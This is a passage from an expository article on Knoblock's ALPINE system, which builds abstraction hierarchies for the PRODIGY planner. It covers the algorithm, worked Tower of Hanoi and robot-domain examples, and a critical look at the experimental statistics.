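**2. Find the strongly connected components.** These are groups of literals in which each member has a path of arrows to every other. A path from a to b means that a can't be lower than b. If there is also a path back, b can't be lower than a, so they must be on the same level. A standard depth-first search finds these groups.

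**3. The algorithm merges each component into one node.** It keeps an arrow between two merged nodes if there was an arrow between any of their members. Knoblock calls the result the reduced graph. It can't contain a loop, because all the nodes in a loop would have belonged to one component and been merged.

**4. The algorithm puts the nodes in a vertical line so that every arrow points downwards.** This is called a topological sort. One way to do it is to repeatedly take a node with no incoming arrows, remove it from the graph, and put it in the next position from the top. Each node becomes one level.

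The algorithm therefore never produces more levels than there are components. If all the literals end up in one component, it returns a single level, which is safe but useless. The arrows may also allow several orders of the components. Theorems 1 and 2 apply to all of these orders, so each gives ordered monotonicity, but some may save more search than others. ALPINE has extra rules for choosing between them and several ways of avoiding unnecessary arrows.

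The algorithm takes O(l) time, so its running time grows at most in proportion to l, the total number of preconditions and effects in all the domain's operators. It goes through each operator once while building the graph, and the time for the remaining steps is proportional to the number of nodes or the number of arrows, whichever is larger. Knoblock's original version took O(l²) time, and he credits Charles Elkan with pointing out that a linear version was possible. The linear version is faster because it links each operator's effects and preconditions through one chosen effect. For an operator with four effects and six preconditions, this takes 12 arrows, while linking every effect to every other effect and every precondition takes 36.

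For a single problem, the cost is O(n·o·l), where

- n is the number of different literals in the graph
- o is the largest number of operators that can achieve any one literal
- l is now the largest number of preconditions and effects in any one of those operators

This can take more time than the computation for the whole domain, because the algorithm may go through the same operator several times, once for each relevant effect. The planner also has to repeat the computation for each new goal. Knoblock still considers the time insignificant, because it is polynomial in the size of the problem's description, whereas planning time is exponential in the length of the solution.

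### The Tower of Hanoi in full

*A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* used an early version of this algorithm on the Tower of Hanoi, and Knoblock uses the puzzle again in his later article because its levels are so clear. The puzzle has three pegs and three disks, one large, one medium and one small. All the disks start on peg 1, and the goal is to move them all to peg 3.

There are nine literals, one for each combination of a disk and a peg, such as "large on peg 1". There are 18 operators, because each of the three disks has six possible moves between pegs. Here is the operator that moves the large disk from peg 1 to peg 3:

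| Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|
| large on peg 1 | large not on peg 1 |
| medium not on peg 1 | large on peg 3 |
| small not on peg 1 | |
| medium not on peg 3 | |
| small not on peg 3 | |

Moving the large disk has the precondition that no smaller disk is on top of it or on the peg it is moving to. Moving the medium disk has the same kind of precondition, but only for the small disk. Moving the small disk requires only that it be on the peg it is moving from.

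Start with the arrows from the operator in the table. Its effects concern "large on peg 1" and "large on peg 3", so the algorithm draws an arrow each way between them. If it picks "large on peg 3" as the chosen effect, it then draws arrows from this literal to the preconditions:

- large on peg 3 → medium on peg 1
- large on peg 3 → medium on peg 3
- large on peg 3 → small on peg 1
- large on peg 3 → small on peg 3

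(The remaining precondition is "large on peg 1", which already has an arrow from "large on peg 3". The word "not" disappears because each node stands for a literal and its negation.)

The other 17 operators give similar arrows. If the algorithm always picks the effect that concerns the disk's new peg, there are 45 different arrows in total. Of these, 18 connect literals about the same disk, and the other 27 run from a larger disk to a smaller one. None runs from a smaller disk to a larger one, because no operator mentions a disk larger than the one it moves.

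The components follow directly. The three literals about the large disk can all reach one another, and so can the three about the medium disk and the three about the small disk. There is no way back from a smaller disk to a larger one, so these are three separate components. Merging them leaves a graph with three nodes and three arrows: large to medium, large to small, and medium to small. Only one order fits these arrows:

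| Level | Literals |
|---|---|
| 2 | large on peg 1, large on peg 2, large on peg 3 |
| 1 | medium on peg 1, medium on peg 2, medium on peg 3 |
| 0 | small on peg 1, small on peg 2, small on peg 3 |

With more disks, the algorithm produces one level per disk. The problem-specific version, which starts from the goal, gives the same three levels for this problem. If the problem involves only the two smaller disks, it produces two levels, while the version for the whole domain still produces three.

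The puzzle also shows that computing the levels takes little work compared with producing the plan. The operators contain 90 preconditions and effects in total with three disks and 2,640 with 20 disks, while the shortest solution for 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves.

Now the planner can use the levels. On level 2 only the large disk exists, so nothing can be in its way and the abstract plan is a single move:

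large from peg 1 to peg 3

On level 1 the medium disk comes back. It starts on peg 1, and the move of the large disk now requires it to be on neither peg 1 nor peg 3. So the planner inserts a move of the medium disk to peg 2. The goal also requires the medium disk to finish on peg 3, so the planner inserts another move at the end:

medium from peg 1 to peg 2; large from peg 1 to peg 3; medium from peg 2 to peg 3

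On level 0 the small disk comes back. Each of these three moves requires it to be out of the way, and the goal requires it to finish on peg 3, so the planner inserts four moves. This gives the full solution of seven moves:

| Step | Move | Level at which it enters the plan | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small from peg 1 to peg 3 | 0 | keeps small off pegs 1 and 2 for step 2 |
| 2 | medium from peg 1 to peg 2 | 1 | keeps medium off pegs 1 and 3 for step 4 |
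| 3 | small from peg 3 to peg 2 | 0 | keeps small off pegs 1 and 3 for step 4 |
| 4 | large from peg 1 to peg 3 | 2 | goal for the large disk |
| 5 | small from peg 2 to peg 1 | 0 | keeps small off pegs 2 and 3 for step 6 |
| 6 | medium from peg 2 to peg 3 | 1 | goal for the medium disk |
| 7 | small from peg 1 to peg 3 | 0 | goal for the small disk |

Montgomery and Durfee describe each level as a set of subproblems, in which the planner achieves the preconditions of each step in the abstract plan and then reaches the final goal. Here level 2 has one subproblem, level 1 has two and level 0 has four, and each takes one move.

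The moves inserted on each level do not affect the larger disks. The two moves inserted on level 1 change only literals about the medium disk, so the large disk still makes its one move from peg 1 to peg 3. The four moves inserted on level 0 change only literals about the small disk, so the other three moves keep their order and destinations.

By Theorem 1, the same is true of every other refinement. Suppose that on level 1 the planner had moved the medium disk to peg 3 and then to peg 2 before moving the large disk. The plan would be longer, but the inserted steps still wouldn't change the large disk's position, because each of them moves only the medium disk.

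The planner can reach the goal here without detours. Knoblock cites work by Robert Holte, Robert Zimmer and Alan MacDonald, who showed analytically and in experiments that dividing the puzzle this way gives the shortest solution with the least work. Fink uses the same three levels for a version with four pegs. The small disk can stay on a spare peg while the other two move, so refinement inserts only two moves of the small disk and the plan takes five moves.

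If we reverse the levels, putting the small disk at the top and the large disk at the bottom, we violate the precondition rule, because moving the medium disk has preconditions about the small disk, which is now on a higher level. The simplest abstract plan is to move the small disk from peg 1 to peg 3. When the planner adds the medium disk back, that disk also has to get from peg 1 to peg 3. This takes extra moves of the small disk, so the planner has to change the part of the plan it had already settled.

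Even with the levels in reverse order, there is an abstract plan that the planner can refine without disturbing it. The plan moves the small disk from peg 1 to peg 3, then to peg 2, back to peg 1, and to peg 3 again, the same four moves it makes in the full solution. This is an example of the monotonic property, which Yang and colleagues proved holds for any assignment of levels. But when the small disk is the only disk in the problem, nothing leads a planner to choose those four moves over a single move that reaches the same peg.

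## How ALPINE obtains more levels

Knoblock's basic algorithm draws an arrow between two literals whenever achieving one might interfere with the other, even if a reasonable planner would avoid the interference. An unnecessary arrow is harmless if it points the same way as the arrows around it, but one that points back up closes a loop, and all the literals in a loop have to share a level. ALPINE gets more levels by leaving out arrows that its planner doesn't need.

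That planner is PRODIGY, which Jaime Carbonell and Steven Minton conceived to test ideas about machine learning in planning (Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues, *Integrating Planning and Learning*, 1995). PRODIGY works backwards from the goal. It takes a goal that doesn't hold yet, chooses an operator that achieves it, and adds that operator to the plan. Any precondition of the operator that doesn't hold becomes a subgoal, which the planner treats the same way.

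Knoblock illustrates ALPINE's changes with a robot that can push or carry boxes between rooms, open and close doors, and lock and unlock them with keys that it may first have to fetch. Some doors will not open at all. Four arrows are enough to show the trouble that the basic algorithm has with this world:

- box in room → robot in room, because a robot that pushes a box through a door goes through it too
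- robot in room → box in room, because pushing a box through a door is one way for the robot to change rooms
- robot in room → door open, because the robot can't go through a closed door
- door open → robot in room, because the robot has to be in a room beside the door to open it

These arrows form two loops, so the boxes, the robot and the doors all share one level. ALPINE can remove the arrow from "robot in room" to "box in room" and the arrow from "door open" to "robot in room". This leaves the chain "box in room" → "robot in room" → "door open", which allows three levels.

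### Telling the robot from the boxes

In the Tower of Hanoi example, each of the 18 possible moves had its own operator. People usually write operators as templates with variables instead, so that one template covers pushing any box through any door:

| Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|
| door connects room X and room Y | box in room X |
| door open | box not in room Y |
| box next to door | robot in room X |
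| robot next to box | robot not in room Y |
| box pushable | |
| box in room Y | |

ALPINE works from the templates, so each node of its constraint graph stands for a class of literals. If the classes depended only on the predicate, "robot in room" and "box in room" would be the same node, and ALPINE could never put the robot's location on a different level from the boxes' locations.

To prevent this, a person supplies a type hierarchy, a tree that sorts everything in the domain into robots, boxes, keys, doors, rooms and so on. The class of a literal then depends on its predicate and the types of its arguments, so "robot in room", "box in room" and "key in room" become three nodes. ALPINE uses only the most specific types in the tree, not broader ones such as "object".

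These classes are still coarse because all boxes must share a level, as must all doors. Knoblock also built an extended version of ALPINE that can separate individual objects. Before drawing any arrows, it fills in the templates using facts that never change, such as which rooms a door connects. It can then put some doors on a higher level and treat others as details, which is useful when the goal mentions only some of the doors.

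The extended version also handles a Tower of Hanoi with a single template for moving any disk. The template refers only to "disk" and "smaller disk", so ordinary ALPINE cannot determine that the large disk never blocks the small one, and it finds no levels. The extended version fills in the disk sizes and finds the usual hierarchy, but this creates many more classes of literals, which increases the running time.

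### Pushing a box to move the box

If the planner needs the robot in room 3, it could have the robot find a box and push it there. This would be a strange way to get to room 3, but the basic algorithm has to allow for it because "robot in room" is one of the effects of pushing.

ALPINE lets a person mark some effects of an operator as primary. PRODIGY may then insert the operator only to achieve one of those effects, and the rest are side effects. For the push, the primary effect is that the box is in the new room. The robot still moves with the box, but PRODIGY never inserts the push in order to move the robot.

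ALPINE makes the same distinction when it draws arrows. For each literal, it looks only at operators that have this literal as a primary effect. The push gives these arrows:

| Literal to achieve | Arrows if all effects count | Arrows with primary effects |
|---|---|---|
| box in room | to robot in room, door open, box next to door, robot next to box, rooms connected, box pushable | the same six |
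| robot in room | to box in room, door open, box next to door, robot next to box, rooms connected, box pushable | none |

Leaving out some of the six arrows makes no difference. For example, walking through a door also requires the door to be open, so ALPINE adds the arrow from "robot in room" to "door open" anyway when it processes walking. But walking doesn't move any boxes, so the arrow from "robot in room" to "box in room" is not added back, and "box in room" can be on a higher level than "robot in room".

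Fink stated the rule behind this method for a whole domain. All the primary effects of an operator must be on the same level, and none of its side effects or achievable preconditions may be on a higher one. He proved that such a hierarchy is ordered monotonic for any planner that inserts an operator only to achieve one of its primary effects. This restriction makes the reasoning much like that for Theorem 2.

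The proof would fail for a planner that used operators for their side effects. Such a planner might have the robot push a box into room 3 to get the robot itself there, and so disturb a plan it had already settled for the boxes.

PRODIGY enforces primary effects through control rules, if-then rules that restrict or order its choices. The rules used for this purpose select certain options, and PRODIGY discards the rest. Veloso and colleagues warn that careless use of these rules can remove a solution from the search. ALPINE can ignore any other control rules because they only narrow the search.

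Fink gives an example in which primary effects keep a planner from finding a plan that exists. A fire in the fireplace heats and lights a room, but its primary effect is heating, since people don't normally light a fire to see by. One warm day the power fails, so the electric light doesn't work, and the goal is to have the room lit. Lighting a fire would achieve this, but a planner that obeys the primary effects can use the fireplace only for heat, so it finds no plan.

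Fink examined a simpler version of the robot's world, without keys. He pointed out that the planner loses nothing there by refusing to push boxes in order to move the robot, because the robot can go alone wherever it can go with a box. Under the basic restrictions, he found only one level in this version. With primary effects there were two, with the positions of the boxes above the robot and the doors.

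### Preconditions that never become subgoals

The basic algorithm draws an arrow to every precondition, in case the planner has to work on it. ALPINE leaves out the arrow in three cases where it can show that this work will not disturb a higher level.

**The precondition is static.** As before, a fact that no operator can change, such as "rooms connected", never becomes a subgoal.

**The precondition already holds because another operator needs it.** Suppose that the planner wants to push a box through a door and inserts a step to open the door. Opening it requires the robot to be in the room beside the door, but so does pushing the box. ALPINE can leave out the arrow from "door open" to "robot in room", whichever way the levels turn out:

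- If "robot in room" is on a higher level than "door open", the planner has already brought the robot to the room for the push. The robot is there when the planner adds the step of opening the door.
- If "robot in room" is on the same level as "door open" or a lower one, the levels already satisfy the constraint that the arrow would have imposed.

This argument depends on where the planner inserts the new step. The hierarchical version of PRODIGY solves a separate subproblem for each part of the abstract plan, so it opens the door when the robot is about to push the box through. Another planner might open the door at the start of the plan, when the robot is three rooms away. It would then have to move the robot to the door first, which would change a literal on a higher level.

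Both plans count as refinements, so the definition of ordered monotonicity applies to both. Knoblock claims only that ALPINE's extensions preserve the property for PRODIGY, whereas Theorem 2 holds no matter which refinement a planner chooses.

**The precondition is the negation of the goal.** The robot can open a door only if it is closed, but a door that isn't closed is already open, so the planner has no reason to open it. "Door closed" therefore never becomes a subgoal of opening a door. If the planner might use the operator to achieve another effect, ALPINE checks the precondition again for that effect.

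Whether an arrow is necessary can depend on why the planner has to achieve a literal. If the robot opens a door to push a box through it, the push has already brought the robot to the right room. If the goal itself is for a certain door to be open or closed, there may be no other step that brings the robot there, so the arrow from the door to the robot's room has to stay. This is why ALPINE put the doors on the same level as the robot in the earlier problem about closing door 12.

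The extended algorithm therefore checks each literal separately for each context in which it can arise, whereas the basic algorithm deals with each literal only once. The extended algorithm does most of this analysis in advance, once per domain, and looks up the results when it builds a hierarchy for a particular problem.

PRODIGY's operators can also have features that the basic algorithm doesn't cover. If an operator needs either of two conditions, ALPINE treats it as needing both, and if an effect occurs only in some situations, ALPINE treats it as always occurring. These simplifications can add unnecessary arrows and so reduce the number of levels, but they can't make the hierarchy unsafe.

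### Adding conditions to the goal

The template for pushing a box requires only that the robot be next to the box and that the box be in room Y. The robot must then be in room Y too, but ALPINE can't infer this from the operators alone.

A person therefore supplies axioms, which are facts that hold in every state of the domain. Here are three of them:

- If a door is open, it is unlocked.
- If the robot is next to a box, the two are in the same room.
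- If two boxes are next to each other, they are in the same room.

ALPINE uses the axioms to add conditions to goals and preconditions. For example, suppose the goal is to have box A next to box B, with A in room 2. The axiom about two boxes gives two conditions: A is in some room, and B is in that same room. ALPINE compares the condition on A with the goal and finds that it already appears there, with room 2 as the room. It therefore doesn't add this condition again, but it carries the room over to the condition on B. The new goal is:

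box A next to box B; box A in room 2; box B in room 2

Any plan that achieves the original goal also achieves this one, even though this one looks harder. The extra condition is useful because it gives the planner something to achieve at a higher level.

Without it, "box next to box" and "box in room" have to share a level. Pushing a box to a door takes it away from whatever it was next to, so moving boxes between rooms can undo "box next to box". "Box in room" therefore can't be lower than "box next to box". But the robot can push box A next to box B only when both boxes are in the same room. If B is still in another room when the planner starts on "A next to B", the planner has to move a box between rooms, so "box next to box" can't be lower than "box in room" either.

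With "B in room 2" in the goal, the planner can put both boxes in room 2 while working on the higher level. When it works on "A next to B" at a lower level, the boxes are already in the same room, so it never has to move either of them through a door. ALPINE can therefore leave out the arrow from "box next to box" to "box in room", and the two literals can have different levels.

The argument for opening a door also applies to the goal if we treat the goal as the preconditions of a final step. That step needs both boxes in room 2, so the step that brings them together can rely on both being there.

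If the goal is P and an axiom guarantees that Q holds whenever P does, ALPINE replaces the goal with "P and Q". If the operator that achieves P has Q as a precondition, the planner can achieve Q before P. Knoblock observes that P may then be considerably easier to achieve.

ALPINE adds conditions to operators in the same way. It gives the push two more preconditions, "robot in room Y" and "door unlocked". Without them, the planner might have to move the robot or unlock the door before opening it. Because the push now requires both, ALPINE can treat an open door as a detail.

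### Choosing one order

When the arrows allow several orders, ALPINE chooses between them according to the kinds of literals on each level:

- A goal literal matches part of the goal.
- A recursive literal is one that the planner may have to achieve on the way to achieving another of the same kind. "Robot in room" is an example, because the robot may have to pass through one room to reach another.
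- A static literal is one that no operator changes.
- A binding literal helps to choose values for the variables in a template, but is not a primary effect of any operator. In a machine-shop domain, literals of this kind assign jobs to machines and times.
- Plain literals are all the rest.

Knoblock gives four rules for choosing the order:

1. Put static literals at the top. If a necessary one is false, the planner should find out before it does any other work.
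2. Put levels with goal literals as high as the arrows allow. Some goals are impossible to achieve, and again it is better to find out early.
3. Merge levels that contain only plain literals if they could be next to each other. Each extra level takes some work to refine, and in the domains he studied, most of the search was on levels with goal or recursive literals.
4. Put binding literals as low as possible, and merge their level with any plain level directly below. Choosing values may take some search, so it is best to postpone it.

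The rule for merging plain levels deliberately reduces the number of levels. In the problem about door 12, ALPINE first found four levels and then merged the bottom two, because separating them wasn't worth the extra work. More levels are useful only if each one takes a substantial part of the search away from the others.

### The three levels of the robot's world

Knoblock gives a full hierarchy for a problem with seven rooms, five boxes and several locked doors. The goal is to have box A next to box D, A in room 4 and B in room 3. ALPINE adds "D in room 4" and produces three levels:

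| Level | Literals |
|---|---|
| 2 | box in room |
| 1 | robot in room; key in room; holding box; holding key; arm empty; door locked; door unlocked; box next to door; box next to box |
| 0 | robot next to box; robot next to door; robot next to key; door open; door closed |

Static literals, such as "rooms connected", also belong at the top.

"Box in room" is alone on the top level. Moving a box also changes the robot's position, but the planner never moves a box just to get the robot somewhere, so "box in room" doesn't have to be on the same lower level as the robot's position.

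On level 1, the robot, the keys and the locks depend on each other. The robot may need a key to unlock a door and reach a room, but to get the key, it may have to go to another room, perhaps through another locked door. None of ALPINE's shortcuts breaks this loop, because a robot that needs to go through a door doesn't already have the key. "Holding box" and "arm empty" probably belong on this level because a robot carrying a box may have to put it down to pick up a key.

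"Box next to box" can be below "box in room" because of the extra condition in the goal. At level 2, the planner ensures that A and D will both be in room 4, so it doesn't bring them together in the wrong room.

The literals on level 0 are details that the planner can handle once it has settled the levels above. Whenever the robot has to be next to a box, it is already in the same room as the box. Whenever it has to open a door, it is already in a room beside the door, and the door is unlocked.

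The push shows how the planner uses the levels. With the two added preconditions, it takes this form:

| Level | Preconditions that appear | Effects that appear |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | rooms connected; box pushable; box in room Y | box in room X; box not in room Y |
| 1 | robot in room Y; door unlocked; box next to door | robot in room X; robot not in room Y |
| 0 | robot next to box; door open | none |

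At level 2, a box can move between any two connected rooms, so the abstract plan is just a route for each box. At level 1, the planner brings the robot to each box, fetches keys, unlocks doors and pushes the boxes into place. At level 0, it adds the steps for walking up to things and opening doors. These steps don't change the boxes' routes or the robot's route from room to room.

A route can still fail at level 1 if it goes through a door the robot can't unlock. Doors don't make a route fail at level 0, because the robot can always open an unlocked door.

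### What a person still has to supply

*Generating abstraction hierarchies* (Knoblock, 2012) describes the approach as "completely automated", with the definition of a problem space and the problem to solve as its only inputs. This is accurate if the definition includes the types, the axioms and the primary effects, as it does for ALPINE, but a person has to write all three in addition to the operators.

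ALPINE can run without being given types, axioms or primary effects. Without types, it treats everything as the same type. Without axioms, it has no conditions to add. If nobody chooses primary effects, Fink notes, ALPINE counts every effect as primary. The resulting hierarchy still has ordered monotonicity, but it may have only one level. ALPINE therefore needs only a correct description of the operators to guarantee ordered monotonicity, but it often needs more human help to produce a useful hierarchy.

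A badly chosen primary effect can make the planner miss a solution, as with the fireplace. A false axiom is more dangerous because it may lead ALPINE to leave out a necessary arrow. For example, if two boxes could be next to each other through a gap in the wall, the axiom that they must be in the same room would be false, and the guarantee could fail.

Types and axioms are facts about the domain, and a person can state them without thinking about levels at all. Primary effects are closer to the judgments of importance that ABSTRIPS needed. Someone who marks the push as a way to move boxes, and not as a way to move the robot, has gone a long way towards deciding that boxes belong above the robot. (Fink and Yang later developed a method for choosing primary effects automatically.)

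Knoblock claimed in 1989 that ALPINE could produce more detailed and effective abstractions than ABSTRIPS while using less knowledge. This more modest claim describes the system better than "completely automated" does. No one has to rank the literals for ALPINE, but the number of levels it finds still depends on how much domain knowledge it is given.

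## What the experiments with ALPINE found

Ordered monotonicity does not guarantee a faster search, so Knoblock had to test whether ALPINE's levels save work. He ran PRODIGY on 700 randomly generated problems in three domains: the robot's world with keys and locked doors, a machine shop, and the simpler robot world of the planner STRIPS. The sample is narrow because two of the domains are versions of the same world, and because ALPINE finds several levels in all three, which it does not do in every domain.

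In the first two domains, he compared PRODIGY alone, PRODIGY with ALPINE's hierarchies, and PRODIGY with hand-written control rules. The rules came from Steven Minton's earlier experiments on machine learning in PRODIGY. Each version had up to 600 seconds of processor time per problem.

### Problems that run out of time

The time limit can determine which system does better in such a comparison. Etzioni and Etzioni (1994), in *Statistical Methods for Analyzing Speedup Learning Experiments*, repeat an invented example from Segre and colleagues, in which a planner attempts five problems before and after learning some rules. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, its total time rises from 2,500 seconds to 2,975, so learning seems to slow it down. With a limit of 3,000 seconds, the total falls from 4,500 to 3,613. The difference comes from a problem that the planner solves in 1,078 seconds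 after learning but could not solve in 3,000 before.

Knoblock dealt with this in two ways. He plotted the total time for every limit up to 600 seconds, which shows whether a different limit would have changed the order of the planners. He also used Etzioni and Etzioni's version of the signed-rank test, which ranks the differences in time between two planners on each problem by size and adds up the ranks in each planner's favor. If the supposedly faster planner runs out of time on a problem, the test counts this as the largest possible loss for it, even if the other planner ran out of time too, so a longer limit could only strengthen a positive result.

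Because the test uses ranks, a huge saving on one problem counts for little more than a moderate one. Suppose ALPINE makes PRODIGY slower by 1, 2 and 3 seconds on three easy problems, and faster by 100 and 200 seconds on two hard ones. It saves 294 seconds overall, but the ranks add up to only 9 in its favor and 6 against. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favorable if there were no real difference between the planners. Here it is 13/32, or about 0.41, while Knoblock counted a result as significant only if the p-value was below 0.05. (He rounded to three decimal places, so a p-value of 0.000 means less than 0.0005.)

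### The robot with keys

The extended robot world has many dead ends, because doors may be locked and keys may be out of reach. In Knoblock's example, the seven-room problem for which ALPINE found three levels, the robot has to get through at least two locked doors.

| | PRODIGY alone | PRODIGY with ALPINE |
|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 194.6 | 19.2 |
| Nodes searched | 4,069 | 194 |
| Steps in the plan | 76 | 45 |

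A node is one possibility the planner looked at during its search. The number of nodes fell by a factor of 21, but the time fell only by a factor of 10, because each node took about twice as long with ALPINE. The 19.2 seconds include the time ALPINE spent building the hierarchy, which accounts for part of the extra time per node.

The full set had 250 problems, 100 of them from Minton's experiments. Those 100 turned out to be easy even without abstraction, because PRODIGY now had the primary effects, so Knoblock added 150 harder ones. Etzioni and Etzioni report that, on what seems to be the same set of roughly 100 problems, PRODIGY without control rules had left 18 unfinished after 150 seconds each. The primary effects, which a person supplied, had probably removed much of the search before ALPINE did anything.

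PRODIGY had the human-supplied primary effects both with and without ALPINE, so they don't directly explain the difference in performance. But ALPINE also relies on them to find its levels, so the difference might have been much smaller without them.

Of the 250 problems, 206 had a solution. PRODIGY with ALPINE solved each of these in less than 200 seconds, but without ALPINE it left some unsolved at the 600-second limit, whether or not it had the hand-written rules. PRODIGY alone also took more than three times as long in total as PRODIGY with ALPINE, and the gap would have been larger without the time limit. The difference was smaller on the 44 problems with no solution, where the planner may have to search every possibility to show that no plan exists, but PRODIGY with ALPINE still finished more of them than PRODIGY alone, in considerably less time.

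Yet Knoblock found no significant difference between any of the versions, on either the solvable or the unsolvable problems. This is because, as in the example with five problems, ALPINE added a little time on many small problems and saved a lot on the large ones. When he looked only at problems with solutions of 40 steps or more, PRODIGY was significantly faster with ALPINE than alone (p = 0.000). The difference between ALPINE and the hand-written rules was still not significant (p = 0.224).

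Knoblock concludes that ALPINE "performs comparably to hand-coded control knowledge". This may be true, but a p-value of 0.224 can't establish it. As Etzioni and Etzioni point out, failing to find a difference is inconclusive, and a larger sample or a longer time limit might reveal one.

ALPINE also led to significantly shorter plans than either PRODIGY alone (p = 0.003) or the hand-written rules (p = 0.000). Shorter plans may be easier for a person to check and quicker for a robot to carry out, but Knoblock measured only processor time, nodes and steps. He did not test whether people could understand or review the plans.

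### When the levels cost more than they save

ALPINE made some problems slower, and Knoblock gives three reasons why this can happen. One is the cost of building and using the hierarchy, which matters most when the problem is easy. The analysis that ALPINE does once per domain takes much longer than building each hierarchy:

| Domain | Analysis in advance (seconds) | Average per problem (seconds) | Range (seconds) |
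|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with keys | 33.9 | 1.5 | 0.4–4.5 |
| Machine shop | 14.9 | 1.4 | 0.4–3.8 |
| STRIPS robot world | 12.3 | 1.2 | 0.3–2.8 |

His solution times include the time for building each hierarchy but not the analysis in advance. The analysis took 33.9 seconds, or about 0.14 seconds per problem over 250 problems, so leaving it out makes little difference for a large set. It would matter to somebody with only one or two easy problems.

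Luck also plays a part, because PRODIGY searches depth-first and its performance depends heavily on which path it tries first. Without a hierarchy, that path may happen to lead straight to a solution, and using the hierarchy may make the planner try a worse one.

The remaining reason is that the planner backtracks across levels when an abstract plan has no refinement. Knoblock observed that abstraction may still reduce the search overall when this happens. He suggested that a future system could keep statistics on how much each abstraction helps or hinders and drop the ones that don't help overall.

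All three sets of experiments used the same planner, so the savings might be quite different with another kind of search. Knoblock (1993), in *Empirical results*, demonstrated the full reduction from exponential to linear search in the Tower of Hanoi. But his earlier work on the puzzle had found a smaller saving with depth-first than with breadth-first search. Bundy, Giunchiglia and colleagues, in *Calculating Criticalities*, later tried ALPINE's hierarchies in the planner AbTweak. The hierarchies helped with the Tower of Hanoi but did worse than rival hierarchies in domains that required much backtracking.

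### The machine shop

In the machine-shop domain, the planner plans how to drill, polish, reshape or paint a set of parts within a fixed amount of time, using machines such as a lathe, a mill and a spray painter. It has to choose the operations, put them in a workable order and schedule them so that no machine has two parts at once.

ALPINE puts scheduling at the bottom of the hierarchy, so PRODIGY chooses the operations and their order before it schedules any of them. In many cases, ALPINE can also put different parts of the goal on different levels, which reduces the search for a valid order.

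In Knoblock's example, part D has to be cylindrical and painted white, with a 4 mm hole, and part E has to be smooth. ALPINE found five levels for this problem. The time fell from 164.7 seconds to 7.0 and the number of nodes from 5,150 to 39, while the length of the plan stayed the same. With so little search left, building the hierarchy would account for a fifth of the total time if it took the average of 1.4 seconds.

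Knoblock again used 250 problems, of which 186 had a solution. On these, PRODIGY took less total time with ALPINE than alone or with hand-written rules. As in the robot's world, the difference was significant for the harder problems, here those with an average solution length of 10 steps or more (p = 0.006 against PRODIGY alone and p = 0.027 against the hand-written rules), but not over the whole set. Over the test set, ALPINE also gave shorter plans than PRODIGY alone (p = 0.000) and the hand-written rules (p = 0.040), although it made no difference to the length in the example.

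The two results against the hand-written rules are weaker evidence than they appear. Etzioni and Etzioni calculate that a researcher who runs nine independent tests at the 0.05 level has a 37% chance of getting at least one false positive. Reducing this chance to about 5% requires a p-value below about 0.0056 in each test. Knoblock reports more than nine tests, so p-values of 0.027 and 0.040 are not strong evidence, and even 0.006 is borderline. The cut-off for a hard problem also differs, at 40 steps in one domain and 10 in the other. If Knoblock chose these cut-offs after seeing the graphs, the p-values for the hard problems overstate the evidence.

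The 64 unsolvable problems show how control rules and abstraction levels differ. A planner with the right rule can often tell immediately that a problem has no solution, while a planner with a hierarchy has to search at least the whole top level first. But if no rule covers the problem, a planner that relies on rules has to search the entire space.

The hand-written rules therefore handled most of the unsolvable problems quickly but did badly on the rest. By the 600-second limit, PRODIGY had used the same total time with ALPINE as with the rules but had finished more problems. It was also significantly faster with ALPINE than alone, this time over all 64 problems (p = 0.000).

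### Rules that the planner learns

Control rules can also be generated automatically. Minton's system used explanation-based learning (EBL), which derives general rules by analyzing how PRODIGY solved earlier problems. Oren Etzioni's system STATIC needs no earlier problems and works from the definition of the domain, as ALPINE does. But STATIC writes a rule only where it can prove that two conditions will interfere, whereas ALPINE draws an arrow wherever they might.

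These were strong competitors. Etzioni and Etzioni give results for PRODIGY on about 100 machine-shop problems, with a limit of 150 seconds on each:

| Control rules | Total time (seconds) | Problems unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| From STATIC | 685 | 1 |
| Hand-written | 948 | 4 |
| From EBL | 1,262 | 6 |
| None | 4,391 | 23 |

Even the rules from EBL, the slowest of the three sets, cut the total time by about 70%. (STATIC's lead over EBL came from just five problems, and the signed-rank test did not find it significant.)

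Knoblock ran EBL and STATIC on his own machine-shop problems. Across all the solvable problems, he found no significant difference between ALPINE and either system. On those with solutions longer than 10 steps, PRODIGY was significantly faster with ALPINE than with EBL's rules (p = 0.000), but he reports no such result against STATIC. On the unsolvable problems, both sets of learned rules performed like the hand-written ones, and PRODIGY again finished more problems with ALPINE.

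Knoblock got the best results on the larger solvable problems by giving PRODIGY both ALPINE's levels and the hand-written rules. The levels determine which conditions the planner deals with first, and the rules guide its choices within each level, so there is little overlap between them. The combination was significantly faster than PRODIGY alone (p = 0.003) and than PRODIGY with any of the three sets of rules (p = 0.000). He says it was also significantly better than ALPINE without rules, but gives p-values only for the comparisons with versions that had no abstraction.

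Learned rules can replace the hand-written ones here. *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* mentions similar results with rules from EBL, and *Integrating abstraction and explanation-based learning in PRODIGY* (1991) describes improvements from combining abstraction with EBL that neither method achieved alone.

### ALPINE against ABSTRIPS

To compare ALPINE with ABSTRIPS, Knoblock ran PRODIGY on 200 problems in the STRIPS robot world, using each system's hierarchies in turn. ABSTRIPS had a single four-level hierarchy for the whole domain.

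His example is the problem about closing door 12, in which the ABSTRIPS hierarchy leads to an abstract plan that sends the robot through a closed door. The results were:

| | Time (seconds) | Nodes searched | Steps in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRODIGY alone | 14.5 | 259 | 25 |
| PRODIGY with ALPINE | 10.2 | 114 | 19 |
| PRODIGY with ABSTRIPS | 83.0 | 1,631 | 19 |

With the ABSTRIPS hierarchy, PRODIGY took almost six times as long as it did with no hierarchy. It still found a plan as short as ALPINE's, so the spoiled abstract plan added search but no extra steps. ALPINE's hierarchy saved only 4.3 seconds on this problem, so PRODIGY would have to solve three like it to make up for the 12.3 seconds of analysis beforehand.

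Knoblock warns that this is "not a completely fair comparison". ABSTRIPS made its hierarchies for STRIPS, which used best-first search and so always continued from the most promising point it had found. If refinement spoiled an abstract plan, STRIPS could switch to a better one fairly soon. PRODIGY searches depth-first and may spend a long time on the spoiled plan before abandoning it. The slowdown therefore comes partly from using the hierarchy in a planner it was not designed for.

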